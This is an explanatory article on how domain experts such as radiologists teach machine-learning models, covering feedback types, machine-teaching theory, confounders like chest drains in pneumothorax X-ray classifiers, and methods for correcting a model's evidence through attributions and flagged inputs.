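# Transparency for the Experts Who Train AI Models

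## What does it mean for an expert to teach a model?

Many artificial intelligence (AI) models learn part of what they do from *domain experts*, people who know a subject well but may know little about machine learning. For example, a radiologist marks the collapsed lungs in a set of X-rays, or a lawyer decides which of two draft clauses is better. Software then uses that judgement to adjust the model, which is called the *learner*.

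A schoolteacher finds out what a pupil has understood by asking questions and reading the steps behind the answers. Experts who train models often have much less information. Many models are *black boxes*, meaning that people can see their inputs and outputs but not the computation in between. Some experts provide labels without ever using the model that learns from them. Transparency for these experts means having some view of the model while they teach it. What they can use that view for depends on how their teaching changes the model.

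### Training in plain steps

A modern image classifier learns to recognise a collapsed lung from examples, not from rules that someone has written down. Developers supply the examples, and an algorithm adjusts the model's *weights*, the numbers that set how strongly its internal units act on one another. *Gradient descent, how neural networks learn*, an online mathematics lesson by 3Blue1Brown, works through the usual textbook case, a small network that reads handwritten digits. The network takes in an image as 784 grey values, one per pixel, and outputs ten numbers, one for each digit. It computes them using 13,002 adjustable numbers, which start at random values, so the first outputs are useless.

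Each training image comes with a label, the digit that it really shows. For an image of a 3, the output for "3" should be 1 and the other nine should be 0. The *loss* measures how far off the outputs are:

$$C = \sum_{j=0}^{9} (a_j - y_j)^2$$

Here $a_j$ is the output for digit $j$ and $y_j$ is the value it should have had. The algorithm averages this over all the training images and computes the *gradient*, which gives the direction of steepest increase in the loss. It then moves every weight a little the other way:

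$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \nabla C$$

For this network, the step is a list of 13,002 small changes. The sign of each change gives the direction to move that weight, and its size reflects how much the weight matters. The learning rate, $\eta$, is a constant that sets the length of the step. The algorithm repeats this process until further rounds hardly reduce the loss. Google's *Linear regression* describes a model at this point as having converged. Developers then test the model on labelled images that were not used in training.

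Only the output and the label enter that sum. Anything else the expert knows about a case, including why the answer is right, doesn't affect training unless someone finds a way to include it in the loss.

Large language models learn by the same kind of adjustment, in stages. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pre-training runs through billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. *Fine-tuning* continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as a large collection of radiological images. Experts do much of their teaching at this later stage, so the model they teach has usually already learned from pre-training.

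### The forms that teaching takes

A label is the simplest feedback an expert can give. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) defines several other types and works out how each can be used in training. Some are used to train a *reward model*, a second model that learns from human judgements to score answers. Its scores are then used to train the original model.

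| Form | What the expert supplies | How it enters training |
|---|---|---|
| Label | The right answer for one case | The loss measures the gap between output and label |
| Demonstration | A whole piece of good work, such as a written X-ray report | The model learns to reproduce it |
| Rating | A score for the model's work, say from 1 to 10 | A reward model learns to predict the score |
| Preference | A verdict on which of two answers is better | A reward model learns to score the better one higher |
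| Correction | An improved version of the model's own answer | Metz and colleagues treat it as a preference for the new version over the old |
| Rubric | A list of written criteria | A person or a model marks answers against the list, and the marks serve as a score |
| Correction of reasons | The evidence that should count, such as an outline of the diseased area | The model learns to find the evidence as well as the answer |

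Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known use of preferences, and the developers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have all relied on it. It usually begins with a language model that developers have fine-tuned on demonstrations. The model writes two or more answers to the same question, and a person picks the better one. The developers fit a reward model $r$ to many such choices, commonly by modelling the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B as $e^{r(A)} / (e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)})$. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make higher-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for straying too far from the starting model. The reward model replaces the expert in this last step, so the expert need not read any of the new answers.

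The forms of teaching differ a good deal in how much information they carry. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) measures this in bits, where one bit answers one yes-or-no question. A right-or-wrong verdict on an attempt carries at most one bit, so a model that makes eight attempts at a problem gets at most eight bits. By the same arithmetic, a preference without ties carries at most one bit, and a rating out of ten carries at most about 3.3. A written demonstration carries far more, but the model cannot tell which parts matter, and it learns the expert's phrasing along with the method.

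Morris and colleagues compared right-or-wrong verdicts with demonstrations by letting training set only 13 numbers for a model that has about 7.6 billion. On school-level mathematics problems, verdicts raised the score from 76% to 91%, and demonstrations raised it to 83%. They take this as a sign that verdicts carry little information but also little noise. The researchers acknowledge that similar problems may have appeared in the model's pre-training data. Mathematics also suits verdicts unusually well because software can check the answer, which it can't do in the same way for an X-ray report.

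Counting bits also ignores how many images a piece of feedback applies to. A label applies to one image, while a single remark about a feature, such as "the tube is the treatment, not the disease", applies to every image with a tube in it. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) classes this kind of feedback as descriptive. Ordinary language can express it at any level of detail or abstraction, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). The hard part is updating the model's weights to reflect the remark.

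Which form teaches best is unsettled. In the eight small grid worlds of *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), demonstrations were most useful at the start, when the learner had little information about the goal, and comparisons became more useful later. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) contains a proof that comparisons leave strictly less ambiguity about the goal than demonstrations or corrections do. I don't see a contradiction there

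The proof assumes that an expert can rank any two courses of action, whereas a demonstration only compares alternatives with the same starting point. An expert with one afternoon will make a tiny fraction of the possible comparisons. When Metz and colleagues tested six forms of feedback on ten simulated tasks, descriptive feedback generally worked best, though demonstrations did better on a swimming task. Software provided the feedback in those tests, so the ranking may not hold for a tired radiologist.

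### Five things an expert may or may not see

Suppose a radiologist is teaching a classifier to detect pneumothorax, a lung collapse caused by air between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows up on the X-ray. The radiologist may or may not be able to see each of five things: the training data, the model's outputs, the reasons for one output, what the model has learned overall, and what her own feedback changed.

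A radiologist may know the training data because she labelled it. *Automated detection of moderate and large pneumothorax on frontal chest X-rays* (Taylor, Mielke and Mongan, 2018) used 13,292 images that radiologists had annotated by eye. Other projects start from a public set of 112,120 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), labelled by software that searched the written reports. *Detection of the location of pneumothorax in chest X-rays* describes those labels as "inherently inaccurate". Some of the 5,302 images labelled "pneumothorax" show none, and two emergency physicians had to check them by eye to find 1,000 real cases. A radiologist with access to the images could notice such errors. She could also notice the chest tubes. In the test images for *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* (Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues, 2021), 75% of the cases with a one-sided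 pneumothorax had a tube, compared with 13% of the cases without pneumothorax.

Outputs are easier to show. The algorithms of Rueckel and colleagues return a score between 0 and 1 for each image. The usual summary of these scores is the AUROC, the probability that a random image with the disease scores higher than a random image without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The final algorithm reached 0.877 on one-sided cases. Outputs let the radiologist find the images that the model gets wrong, but they don't show what in the image produced the score.

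An expert teaching a model needs to know the reasons for individual outputs. For X-rays, these usually take the form of an overlay on the image. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that gives the clinician a heatmap next to its probability score. If the heatmap highlights a chest drain instead of the edge of the lung, the model may have reached a correct answer through a *confounder*, a feature that merely accompanies the disease in the training data. The expert also needs to check that the overlay is *faithful*, because it may not describe what the model computes.

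An overlay covers only one image, so to see what the model has learned overall, the radiologist can split the test images into groups. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) reports that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did this with a classifier trained on the NIH images and found an AUROC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. She can also look inside the model with a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rewrites the model's internal numbers as a few active features, many of which people can name. The method in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) gives an AI auditor a row of X-rays with an overlay on the patches where one feature is most active. The auditor then decides, as a radiologist could, whether the feature is a spurious cue, such as a tube, an electrode or text on the image.

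To see what her feedback changed, an expert needs to compare the model before and after, with nothing else altered. The AUROC of the algorithm by Rueckel and colleagues rose from 0.726 to 0.877 between two versions. The later version had expert-verified outlines for all its pneumothorax images, while the earlier one had them for 47%. But the team had also added images from other clinics, so a radiologist who drew outlines could not tell how much of the gain came from her work. Zhao and colleagues' results come closer to showing what expert knowledge changed. After they used clinical knowledge about drains to develop their classifier, a partial correlation that gauges its reliance on drains fell from 0.53 to 0.07. The share of false alarms that came from images with drains fell from 40% to 19%, near the 16% expected if drains played no role.

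### Engineers in between, and the interactive alternative

Engineers usually control which of these views an expert gets. Zhao and colleagues describe the conventional arrangement, in which clinicians specify the problem and the intended use, and engineers decide about data preparation, model design, training and evaluation. In *Power to the People*, Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues described much the same arrangement in an earlier generation of machine learning, using the example of a project to sort protein structures into families. The engineers would compute a grouping and then meet the biochemists, who objected that two proteins did not belong together or that a group was too small. The engineers then adjusted the parameters and brought a new grouping to the next meeting. Caruana, who worked on the project, and his colleagues found this so frustratingly slow that they built algorithms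 that let people inspect many groupings in one sitting.

Amershi and colleagues call this *interactive machine learning*. The model updates as soon as the person gives input, and each update changes one aspect of its behaviour by a small enough amount that the person can see the effect. Fails and Olsen brought the term into research on human-computer interaction in 2003 with Crayons, a program for separating an object in a picture from its background. The user marks a few pixels with brushstrokes, the program classifies the whole picture, and the user paints again where it went wrong. Most users reported that they were looking for the misclassified parts, so the output guided what they taught next. People can also learn about their own skills by training a model. A professional cellist who trained a program to recognise her gestures discovered that her bowing was less precise than she had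 believed.

In these quick rounds, either the system or the person can pick the examples. In *active learning* the system picks them, and *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (2024) describes the person's usual role in such arrangements as a labelling "oracle". This reduces the number of labels needed, but in a study by Cakmak and colleagues that Amershi and colleagues recount, a robot's constant questions annoyed its teachers, and some lost track of what they were teaching. *Machine Teaching* (2017) proposes that domain experts choose the examples and counterexamples instead and explain why they differ, with no machine learning specialist in charge.

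Crayons could retrain between brushstrokes because its model was small. With larger models, each round takes longer, even when no engineer is involved. In Zhao and colleagues' system, a clinician describes the task in ordinary language to a coding agent, an AI program that writes and runs software. The agent returns a structured specification for the clinician to check. It then tries up to 30 changes to the code, with half an hour for each, and keeps only those that improve a validation score fixed in advance. In the trial, the clinician received an email when the work was finished. All six clinicians who tried the system found the communication efficient and agreed that the agent understood their goals, but they wanted extensive external testing before anyone used such a model on patients.

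## Why is it not enough to correct a model's wrong answers?

The most direct way to teach a model is to check its answers and correct the wrong ones. An expert can do this while seeing only the model's outputs. One argument that this is not enough comes from *machine teaching*, the mathematical study of how to choose examples for a learner, and concerns how many examples a teacher needs. Another is that a model can reach right answers for wrong reasons, in which case the teacher finds nothing to correct.

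### Choosing examples for a known learner

Suppose a radiologist has sorted 1,000 X-rays by the width of the gap between the lung and the chest wall. The gap is wide enough to need treatment from the 620th image onwards, and she wants a model to learn this cut-off. She knows that the model can only learn rules of the form "positive from the $n$th image onwards". There are 1,001 such rules, including the one where no image is positive. If she labels image 619 negative and image 620 positive, only the correct rule fits.

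These two images form a *teaching set*. In general, let $X$ be the set of possible cases and $H$ the set of rules the learner might adopt. The teacher knows the right rule, $h^*$, which belongs to $H$. A set of cases from $X$ is a teaching set if $h^*$ is the only rule in $H$ that labels all of them correctly. The size of the smallest teaching set is $t$, which is 2 here.

A teacher who chooses the examples can greatly reduce the number a learner needs. In *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018) consider a learner that must locate a threshold on a line to within 0.001. It needs about 1,000 labeled examples if they are random, or about ten if it chooses which examples to have labeled, because each label halves the remaining range. A teacher who knows the threshold needs only two examples, however small the permitted error.

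But the radiologist's pair only works because she knows how the model orders the images. Suppose the model measures something else, which still puts all 619 negative images before all 381 positive ones but shuffles the order within each group. Image 619 might then come 100th and image 620 900th. Her two labels would leave 800 possible rules, the worst of which calls 519 negative images positive. A different pair would leave only the correct rule, but she can't identify that pair without knowing the model's ordering.

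A true label can even teach the wrong rule. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, the learner has to find the number $\theta$ in $y = \theta x$. Say that the right value is 2, and the teacher supplies the correct example $x = 1$, $y = 2$. Ordinary least squares, the standard way of fitting a line, gives $\theta = 2$. Ridge regression, a common variant, adds a penalty $\lambda\theta^2$ that favours small values, and gives

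$$\theta = \frac{xy}{x^2 + \lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the learner's estimate is 1, half the right value. To teach this learner the right value with one example at $x = 1$, the teacher has to claim that $y$ is 4. She needs to know $\lambda$ to work out how far her claim must be from the true $y$.

### Teaching a learner by testing it

Experts seldom know which rules a model can adopt. In *Teaching a black-box learner*, Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues (2019) studied a teacher in this position who does know the right rule. If she also never looks at what the learner does with her examples, she can in general do no better than supply random ones.

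A teacher who doesn't know which measurement a learner uses may have to label every item. Suppose each item consists of three measurements. The positive items are (1, 2, 3), (2, 1, 3) and (2, 3, 1), and the negative items are the same lists with minus signs. The learner classifies items by putting a threshold on one of the measurements. If the teacher knew it was the first, she would only need to label (1, 2, 3) and (−1, −2, −3), the two items closest to zero on that measurement. If she doesn't know and leaves out (1, 2, 3), a learner that uses the first measurement can put its threshold at 1.5 and get that item wrong, because the other two positive items both have a 2 in first place. The same can happen with any item she leaves out, so she has to label all six. With 500 measurements, the same construction has 1,000 items, and she has to label all of them, although two would be enough if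 she knew which measurement the learner used.

The link to random examples comes from a standard result about samples. Let $\epsilon$ be the error that the teacher will tolerate, and let $d$ be the *VC dimension*, the largest number of cases that the learner's rules can label in every possible way. If a learner agrees with the right rule on a random sample of roughly $d/\epsilon$ cases, its error on new cases from the same source is very probably below $\epsilon$. A teacher who cannot safely leave out any of the sample therefore needs about as many examples as if they were chosen at random. This is a worst-case result, which shows that she needs this many for some collections of possible learners, but not necessarily for all.

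The position changes if she can test the learner between examples. Dasgupta and colleagues give a method that finds a teaching set with an expected size of at most

$$\left(1 + t\log_2(2|X|)\right)\left(\ln|H| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

where $|X|$ is the number of cases, $|H|$ is the number of rules open to the learner, and $\delta$ is the chance of failure that the teacher accepts. She needs an upper limit on $|H|$ but no other knowledge of the rules. For the 1,000 X-rays, with $\delta$ at 5%, the bound is about 227 examples, whichever way the learner orders the images. For a million X-rays, it is only about 720.

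The teacher starts by giving every case the same small weight, $1/|X|$, and a random threshold. In each round, the learner returns a rule that fits all the examples so far, and the teacher tests it on every case in $X$. If the rule makes no errors, she stops. Otherwise, she keeps doubling the weights of the cases it got wrong until they add up to at least 1. Whenever a case's weight passes its threshold, the case becomes a teaching example. Cases that the learner keeps getting wrong are therefore the most likely to become examples.

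The proof starts from the smallest teaching set, which has $t$ cases. Every wrong rule gets at least one of these cases wrong, since otherwise it would fit the whole set. Every doubling therefore raises the weight of at least one of the $t$ cases. No weight can exceed 2, so each can double at most $\log_2(2|X|)$ times, which allows at most $t\log_2(2|X|)$ doublings in total. Each doubling adds less than 1 to the total weight, which began at 1, and this gives the first bracket.

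The second bracket, $\lambda = \ln(|H|/\delta)$, sets how low the random thresholds tend to be. The expected number of examples is at most $\lambda$ times the total weight. Once the cases a wrong rule gets wrong together weigh at least 1, the chance that none of them has become an example is at most $e^{-\lambda} = \delta/|H|$. Summed over all the rules, the chance of failure is at most $\delta$.

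Dasgupta and colleagues also ran the method on real learners, stopping when accuracy was within 0.01 of that from the full data. It needed 19 examples for one artificial set of 4,000 points and 4,445 for a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. The bound holds even for a learner that always returns the least helpful rule that fits the examples. In *Teaching with Limited Information on the Learner's Behaviour*, Cicalese, Filho and colleagues (2020) prove better bounds for learners that move to a nearby rule or choose at random among those that fit.

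The method reduces the number of training examples but doesn't save the expert any time. To find the learner's errors, the radiologist needs the right answer for all 1,000 images, so she has done all the labelling by the end of the first round. She can't skip even one image, because the learner might use a rule that is wrong only on that image.

Seeing slightly more of the learner's state does save the teacher work. In a second scheme from the same paper, the learner returns "?" whenever the rules that still fit the examples disagree about a case. The teacher goes through the cases in random order and labels only the ones that get a "?". If the rule is a threshold on 1,000 ordered images, she labels about 14 of them on average. The scheme suits simple learners best, since a network flexible enough to fit either label would return "?" almost everywhere.

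*Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2018) shows how a teacher can learn more from testing a learner by assuming more about it. The learner computes a weighted sum of features, and the teacher knows how it updates its weights. She can't see the weights, and she describes each case by different features from the learner's, so she works out the weights in terms of her own features by testing it. If she uses two features, and the learner outputs 3 on the test case (1, 0) and −1 on (0, 1), then the weights are 3 and −1. In general, she needs as many test cases as she has features, and she finds the weights by solving a set of linear equations.

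She then picks the example that will bring the learner closest to the target. Let $v$ be her estimate of the weights, $v^*$ the right weights, $g$ the gradient that an example would produce and $\eta$ the learning rate. After one training step, the squared distance to the target is

$$\|v - \eta g - v^*\|^2 = \|v - v^*\|^2 - 2\eta\langle v - v^*, g\rangle + \eta^2\|g\|^2$$

The angle brackets stand for the sum of the products of matching entries. Only the last two terms depend on the example, so she picks the example that makes their sum smallest. Under suitable conditions, the number of examples she needs grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy she wants.

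How well this works depends on how much each answer reveals. If the learner answers only yes or no, the exam can't recover the weights exactly. The number of questions then grows roughly with the square of the number of features, and the teacher must also know the overall size of the weights. Even so, when Liu and colleagues used yes-or-no answers to teach a learner to tell handwritten 7s from 9s, their teacher did about as well as one that could see everything. The teacher started with easy images and gradually moved to harder ones.

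### The case for testing alone

The teacher in these proofs doesn't need to look inside the model. Dasgupta and colleagues' teacher uses only the model's answers, and Liu and colleagues' exam recovers a simple model's weights from its answers. One could conclude that an expert needs only good tests.

There are good reasons to think that correcting a model's answers is enough. A model affects patients only through its answers, which tests can measure directly. An explanation may misdescribe how the model reached an answer, and it may reassure an expert about a model that is often wrong. Doctors also use some drugs because trials show that they work, before anyone understands how.

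Tests can also uncover bad reasons. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues exposed the chest-drain problem without examining the classifier's internals, by comparing its performance on images with and without drains. This comparison produced a number that anyone could check, whereas a heatmap has to be interpreted by an expert.

If a model passes tests that include every kind of case it will ever be given, its reasons don't matter. But somebody has to think of those cases. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues could compare images with and without drains because they already suspected that drains affected the model's answers.

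### Two rules that agree on every case

Suppose a model is trained on 100 X-rays of sick patients from a hospital that prints its mark in the corner of every image, and 100 X-rays of healthy patients from a clinic that prints no mark. The model could learn to tell the two groups apart by the lung or by the mark, which is a confounder because it has nothing to do with the disease itself.

| X-ray | Number in the training data | Answer from the lung | Answer from the mark |
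|---|---|---|---|
| Sick patient, mark | 100 | Sick | Sick |
| Healthy patient, no mark | 100 | Healthy | Healthy |
| Sick patient, no mark | 0 | Sick | Healthy |
| Healthy patient, mark | 0 | Healthy | Sick |

Both rules are right on all 200 images, so the labels can't determine which one the model learns. That depends on the design of the learner and on chance, and a mark that always has the same shape and position may well be easier to learn than a faint line at the edge of a lung. With either rule, the model would make no errors for an expert to correct, even on a thousand more images from the same two places or on 50 of the 200 set aside as a test, because the pattern holds there too.

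The method of Dasgupta and colleagues has the same limitation. If $X$ consists of these 200 images, the teacher tests the rule that uses the mark, finds no errors and accepts it. The theorem still holds, because the two rules agree on every image in $X$, but it does not cover cases outside $X$, where the rules differ.

A single image from the bottom half of the table would show which rule the model uses, and sometimes one turns up by chance. If the clinic starts sending its sick patients for X-rays, the model that uses the mark will label all of them healthy, and somebody will notice. An expert who already suspects the mark can cover it on ten images and see whether the answers change, which takes a few minutes.

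Random testing is a less reliable way to find images that break the pattern. If one image in 1,000 breaks it, a random test set of 200 has an 82% chance of containing none, and it takes about 3,000 images to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Even then, the result might be one error in 3,000, which looks like excellent performance. The standard guarantee about random samples doesn't help, because it only covers new cases from the same source as the old ones.

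Real confounders rarely match the label perfectly. On the test images of Rueckel and colleagues, a model that looked only for chest tubes would miss a quarter of the one-sided pneumothorax cases and raise many false alarms. Training on images like these with correct labels would therefore push the model to look at the lung, but not to ignore tubes. As long as the disease is more common in training images that show a tube, using the tube as one clue can lower the loss. This harms patients with an untreated pneumothorax, who have no tube yet and most need the condition to be noticed.

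Some confounders are also much harder to think of than a tube. Radiologists have learned to ignore marks, borders and the position of the patient's arms, so they may not think to test them. A model can pick up a slight difference in contrast between two scanners that no human would see, or a combination of features that are harmless individually. An expert can easily check 20 yes-or-no features one at a time, but those features have over a million combinations. And if every hospital in the project prints a mark on the images of its sickest patients, nobody has the cases that would expose a model's reliance on the mark.

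Seeing the model's reasons helps because the expert doesn't need a case that exposes the flaw. A faithful heatmap of any one of the 100 marked images would highlight the corner instead of the lung, even though the answer is correct. The expert would still need to test her suspicion, but she would know to do it by covering the mark. If the model relies on the contrast of the whole image, however, the heatmap may be spread over the lungs and look sensible, so she could miss the problem.

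Even after she finds the problem, she can't fix it by confirming the 200 labels, because they are already correct. She needs to collect new images or find a way to tell the model to ignore the mark.

### Naming the feature that separates two cases

In *discriminative feature feedback*, the expert gives a reason along with the right answer. *Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (2018), by Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues, gives the example of a learner that classifies a seahorse as a mammal and cites a horse it has already seen as the most similar case. The expert replies that a seahorse is a fish and names living in water as a feature that distinguishes it from the horse. If the learner's answer is right, the expert gives no feedback.

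The feature only has to separate a group of animals that includes seahorses from a group that includes horses. It doesn't have to separate all fish from all mammals, so living in water can be the feature even though whales live in water too. This makes it easier to supply than a definition of a fish.

The learner builds a list of rules from the features that the teacher names. In a run on a standard set of 101 animals, it began with a frog, so its default answer was "amphibian". It then got a herring wrong, and the feedback was "fish, because it has no legs", so it added the rule that animals with no legs are fish. When that rule led it to call a sea snake a fish, the feedback was "reptile, because it has no fins", and the learner narrowed the rule to animals with fins but no legs. It made 14 mistakes before it classified every animal correctly. Software simulated the teacher, picking at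 random among the features that separated the misclassified animal from the earlier one.

Suppose the cases fall into $m$ groups, all members of a group share a label, and some single feature separates any two groups with different labels. Then the learner makes at most $m^2$ mistakes. Each rule in the list remains true of the whole group it started from, and there is never more than one rule per group, so there are at most $m$ rules. Each new condition on a rule permanently excludes at least one more group, so no rule has more than $m$ conditions. Every mistake adds exactly one condition to the list, so the total number of mistakes is at most $m \times m$.

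The limit doesn't depend on the total number of features, so an expert can choose from as many as she likes. If she uses only $k$ different features, the limit falls to $km$. Dasgupta and Sabato (2020) prove in *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* that no algorithm can do better than the order of $m^2$ in the worst case.

All this assumes a teacher who never slips and cases that fit the groups. Dasgupta and Sabato allow for $e$ exceptions, such as a platypus among the mammals. One could give exceptions groups of their own, but with $f$ available features this can take up to $m + fe$ groups. With 10 groups, 3 exceptions and 21 features, that makes 73 groups and a limit of 5,329 mistakes. Their own algorithm changes a rule only after it has collected enough evidence for the change, and it deletes rules that grow too long. Its limit is

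$$(m + e)\left((s + 1)(m - 1) + e + 2\right)$$

where $s$ is the largest number of exceptions for which the teacher names the same feature against the same ordinary case. Even if all three exceptions coincide in this way, the limit is 533. Sabato (2022), in *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback*, brought the dependence on the number of exceptions down from quadratic to linear.

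Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato (2025), in *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes*, drop the assumption about groups. They allow any set of possible teachers, where each teacher combines a way of labelling cases with a way of choosing features. For each set, they define a number called the DFF dimension and prove that it equals the smallest upper limit on mistakes that a deterministic learner can guarantee.

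One of their examples shows how much naming a feature can help. Each case has infinitely many yes-or-no features, and the label always matches one particular feature, but the learner doesn't know which. If the learner receives only labels, an opponent can choose cases that make it wrong every time, because infinitely many features remain possible after each case. With feature feedback, the learner answers "no" and cites a case in which every feature is "no". When it makes its first mistake, the teacher has to name a feature that differs between the two cases. That feature is the one that determines the label, so the learner makes no more mistakes.

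The gap is infinite only if the list of candidate features is infinite. With 1,000 candidates, a learner that follows the majority of those remaining makes at most nine mistakes when learning from labels alone, because each mistake rules out at least half of them.

Bar Oz and colleagues also find that a teacher's errors can do more harm when she gives richer feedback, such as reasons, than when she gives only labels. If the DFF dimension is $D$ and the teacher departs from her own rule in $k$ rounds, their learner makes at most $(k + 1)D + k$ mistakes. It restarts after every $D + 1$ mistakes, because it can make that many only if at least one piece of feedback was wrong. For some sets of teachers, no algorithm can do much better, so each slip can lead to about $D$ more mistakes. With labels alone, the best algorithms make about one extra mistake per slip, plus a term that grows more slowly.

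The 200 X-rays are easy for this kind of learner. Suppose it starts with a healthy patient and then calls the first sick patient healthy. The radiologist replies "sick, because the edge of the lung has come away from the chest wall". The learner adopts that feature as its rule and makes no more mistakes. The mark never enters the rule, which can only contain features she has named. She would not have this protection if the learner could also choose features itself. If it chose the mark, all its answers would be right, and the protocol would never require her to give a reason.

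In the published reviews of the 2018 paper, a referee for the machine learning conference NIPS objected that the method seems to shift the entire effort of building the model to the user. This is true in the animal experiment, where each correction supplied one of the 14 conditions in the final list. The learner must also be able to compute every feature that the expert names. That is simple for "has no legs" in a table of animals, but a neural network receives an X-ray as a grid of pixels, with no entry for the edge of the lung.

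## How can an expert correct the evidence behind a prediction?

Even when a model receives only pixels, a radiologist can point to the ones that matter. If software shows her which pixels drove a prediction, she can flag the ones that should not have counted, and training can use her flags. Teso and Kersting call this *explanatory interactive learning* in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*. The expert sees an explanation next to each answer and can correct the answer, the explanation or both. How well this works depends on how the software finds the evidence and how a flag changes the model's weights.

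### Finding the evidence

An *attribution* is a score for how much one part of an input contributed to an output. When the input is an image, a heatmap, or *saliency map*, shows these scores as colours on top of it.

The *input gradient*, one of the simplest attributions, measures how the model's output would change if a given pixel became slightly brighter and the weights stayed fixed. Training uses a similar calculation, but keeps the image fixed and measures how the loss would change if each weight changed a little. The output is sensitive to pixels with large gradients, whether positive or negative.

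A model with two inputs is enough to show this. Let $x_1$ be 1 if the lung has come away from the chest wall and −1 if it hasn't. Let $x_2$ be 1 if the image carries the hospital's printed mark and −1 if it doesn't. The model computes

$$z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the patient is sick. Suppose that every sick patient in the training data has the mark and no healthy patient does. The loss then depends only on the sum of the two weights, and training might end with $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 3$. For a sick patient with the mark, $z$ is 4 and $p$ is 0.982, which is a confident and correct answer. The input gradient is $p(1-p)$ times each weight, or 0.018 for the lung and 0.053 for the mark. The answer is three times as sensitive to the mark as to the lung.

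LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", needs only the model's outputs. It divides the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words in a document or patches of an image. It then makes many copies of the input with some parts hidden and runs the model on each copy. Finally, it fits a simple model $g$ to the results by minimising

$$\sum_{x'} \pi(x, x')\,\big(f(x') - g(x')\big)^2$$

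Here $f$ is the original model, $x$ is the input to explain, $x'$ is one of the altered copies, and $\pi$ gives more weight to copies close to $x$. In Teso and Kersting's version, $g$ is a weighted sum of the parts, and the explanation consists of its weights, only a few of which may be nonzero.

To apply LIME to the sick patient's X-ray, we can hide a part by setting its value to 0, which is halfway between the values for present and absent.

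| Lung | Mark | Model's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | Visible | 0.982 |
| Visible | Hidden | 0.731 |
| Hidden | Visible | 0.953 |
| Hidden | Hidden | 0.500 |

If all four copies count equally, each part's best-fitting weight is the average change it makes. The lung adds 0.13 on average and the mark adds 0.35, so LIME also shows that the model relies mostly on the mark.

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, found that input gradients and LIME usually highlighted the same words or pixels. An exception was a dataset the researchers made by combining measurements of iris flowers and breast tumours. Accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when they removed the flower measurements from the test data, so the model was clearly using them. The input gradients showed this, but LIME picked out only one important feature, which came from the tumour data. LIME was also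 slower, taking 1.54 seconds to explain one image of a digit, compared with 0.000045 seconds for input gradients. Speed matters if training has to recompute the explanations at every step.

### Penalising the wrong evidence

Ross and colleagues add the expert's flags to the loss. The new loss has three terms:

$$L = E + \lambda_1 R + \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

Here $E$ measures wrong answers and $R$ measures wrong reasons. They are sums over the training cases $n$, the inputs $d$ of each case and the possible classes $k$:

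$$E = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk}, \qquad R = \sum_{n,d} A_{nd}\Big(\sum_{k} \frac{\partial \log \hat{y}_{nk}}{\partial x_{nd}}\Big)^2$$

The first term compares the model's predictions with the labels. The label $y_{nk}$ is 1 if case $n$ belongs to class $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the probability the model gives that class. In the second term, $x_{nd}$ is input $d$ of case $n$, such as one pixel, and $A_{nd}$ is 1 if the expert has flagged that input as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The term therefore grows only when the output is sensitive to flagged inputs. The third term is a standard penalty on large weights, where $\theta_i$ is the model's $i$th weight. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the two penalties.

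In the small model, the radiologist flags the mark, so $A$ is 0 for the lung and 1 for the mark. With two classes, the expression inside the large brackets is $(1-2p)\,w_2$. For the sick patient with the mark, that is −2.89, and its square is 8.36. A model with weights 4 and 0 ignores the mark, so its second term is 0. It gives the same answer with the same confidence, so the first term is 0.018 for both models. With $\lambda_1 = 1$ and the third term left out, the total is about 8.38 for the model that relies on the mark and 0.018 for the one that doesn't, so the flag separates two models that the labels could not.

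For a sick patient without the mark, the original model computes $1 - 3 = -2$, which gives a probability of 0.12, so it calls the patient healthy. The corrected model still gives 0.982.

Ross and colleagues penalise a model for relying on the wrong evidence instead of rewarding it for relying on the right evidence. They do this because a good model may have small gradients even for relevant pixels when it predicts with high confidence, and nobody knows in advance how large those gradients should be. This approach also suits an expert who can tell that a printed mark is irrelevant but can't outline everything that matters. The model can still use a flagged pixel despite the penalty, so a slightly careless outline does limited harm.

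One test of the method added a small grey square to a corner of each image in a set of handwritten digits. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A network that scored 96% on the original test images scored 55% on those with the random squares. It recovered its original accuracy when the squares were flagged.

Flagging every image would be a lot of work, and another of their experiments suggests that it may not be necessary. They made tiny colour images that a network could classify by either of two rules, one about the corners and one about the top row. Without flags, the network always learned the corner rule. Flagging the corners in about 1,000 images, or 5% of the training data, made it switch to the other rule. Fifty flagged images were enough if every training batch included some of them. However, these flags were all correct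 and all marked the same pixels.

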